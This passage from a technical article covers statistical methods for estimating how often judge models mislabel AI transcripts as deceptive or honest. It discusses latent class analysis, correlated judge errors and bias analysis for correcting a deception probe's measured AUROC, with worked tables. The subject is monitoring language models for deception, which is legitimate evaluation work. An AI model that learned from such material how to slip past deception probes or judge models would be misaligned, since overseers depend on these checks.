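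A third labeller removes the need for a second population. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain that one population then provides seven free proportions from which to estimate seven unknowns. They analysed three radiologists' readings of 1,692 asbestos workers' chest X-rays. The first and third radiologists appeared more accurate than the second, but Walter and Irwig note that the same data could arise if those two tended to make the same mistakes.

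### Judges with the same blind spots

When two judge models have the same weakness, such as missing lies that take specialist knowledge to spot, latent class analysis treats their shared mistakes as evidence that they are right. If the two judges always give the same verdict, the only solution with a positive J is that both are perfect.

In a less extreme case, two judges each have the running example's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90. They label two sets of 10,000 transcripts, one with 20% deceptive transcripts and the other with 50%. The table shows the expected counts if the judges' errors are independent and if they have a correlation of 0.4 within each true class.

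| Verdict | 20% deceptive, independent | 20% deceptive, correlated | 50% deceptive, independent | 50% deceptive, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say deceptive | 1,360 | 1,776 | 3,250 | 3,750 |
| Only the first does | 1,040 | 624 | 1,250 | 750 |
| Only the second does | 1,040 | 624 | 1,250 | 750 |
| Neither does | 6,560 | 6,976 | 4,250 | 4,750 |

Because the judges are equally accurate, the six equations reduce to a simple relation. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate, r the share that each judge flags and b the share that both flag, then

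b = (s + f) × r − s × f

Each judge flags 24% of the first population and 45% of the second. With the independent counts, subtracting one population's equation from the other's gives s + f = (0.325 − 0.136)/0.21 = 0.90. The product s × f is then 0.08, so s is 0.80 and f is 0.10, which are the correct values. With the correlated counts, s + f is 0.94 and s × f is 0.048, so s is 0.89 and f is 0.05 (a specificity of 0.95). Correcting an AUROC of 0.776 with these rates gives 0.85, whereas the correct rates give 0.95. The data can't reveal the error, because six unknowns can fit six proportions exactly.

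A correlation of 0.4 between judges' errors is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By Kohli's measure, the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene method, a form of latent class analysis, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority views.

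With more labellers, we can check how well the model fits, but the check is unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which gave correlated results in sick patients. The usual checks identified the correct pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly identified the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. Assuming independence inflated the correlated tests' estimated sensitivity by a median of 9 percentage points.

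The assumption that error rates are equal in both populations is also doubtful for judge models, as Fiedler's results showed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about software agents. Two datasets with very different shares of deception probably also contain different kinds of lies.

Without any assumption about dependence, the verdicts alone do not narrow the range of possible true rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. A panel could have produced the same pattern of verdicts on deceptive transcripts as on honest ones, whatever that pattern is, and the data would then fit any deception rate from 0 to 100%. Information from outside the panel narrows the range. If a labeller flags 24% of transcripts, and a developer knows that its sensitivity is at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.90, the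 paper's formulas put the true rate between 15.6% and 30%.

### Trying out plausible error rates

Quantitative bias analysis assumes error rates and calculates what each would imply. The assumed values, called bias parameters, usually come from validation studies or other outside sources, according to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software for the method. When no validation study is possible, researchers can still try a range of values and see how much the conclusion changes.

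Suppose that a probe has a measured AUROC of 0.776 on a test set where 24% of the labels are positive, and that nobody knows the labeller's error rates. If sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95, J is 0.85 and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true deception rate of (0.24 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 22.4%. PPV is then 0.838 and NPV 0.971, so the attenuation factor is 0.809. If the errors are nondifferential, the true AUROC is

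0.5 + (0.776 − 0.5)/0.809 = 0.84

The next table repeats the calculation for two other pairs of error rates. The last column drops the assumption of nondifferential error and instead assumes that honest transcripts the labeller wrongly flags score higher on the probe than other honest ones 75% of the time, as they might if the probe had learned the labeller's mistakes. It also assumes that probe scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that missed lies score like other lies.

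| Sensitivity and specificity | Implied deception rate | Attenuation factor | True AUROC, nondifferential errors | True AUROC, probe shares the false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 22.4% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 20.0% | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.70 and 0.85 | 16.4% | 0.41 | 1.17 | 0.83 |

No AUROC can exceed 1, so the data rule out the last pair if errors are nondifferential. The test can rule out many other pairs as well. If q is the share of positive labels, the correction for nondifferential errors can be written as

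true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) × q(1 − q) × [1/(q + specificity − 1) + 1/(sensitivity − q)]

With the numbers above, the result is impossible if specificity is below about 0.88 or sensitivity is below about 0.41, regardless of the other value. These limits are less strict in a small test set.

A developer can also run a probabilistic bias analysis with randomly drawn error rates, as Burstyn and Luta did for night-shift work. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads brain scans, used this method because its reference labels, radiologists' verdicts, could be wrong. It discarded draws that implied negative numbers of patients and took the share remaining as evidence of how well the assumptions fitted the data. In the probe example, suppose that every sensitivity from 0.60 to 1 and every specificity from 0.80 to 1 is equally likely. About 58% of the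 pairs give a possible AUROC. Among these, the median true AUROC is 0.87, and 95% of the values lie between 0.79 and 0.99.

That range still assumes nondifferential error. The table's last column shows how the results change if the probe shares the labeller's false positives. The pair that seemed impossible then fits the data with a true AUROC of 0.83, and the 0.95 in the row above falls to 0.79. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* therefore runs its bias analysis under both nondifferential and differential error, and a developer whose labels come from a judge model has good reason to do the same.
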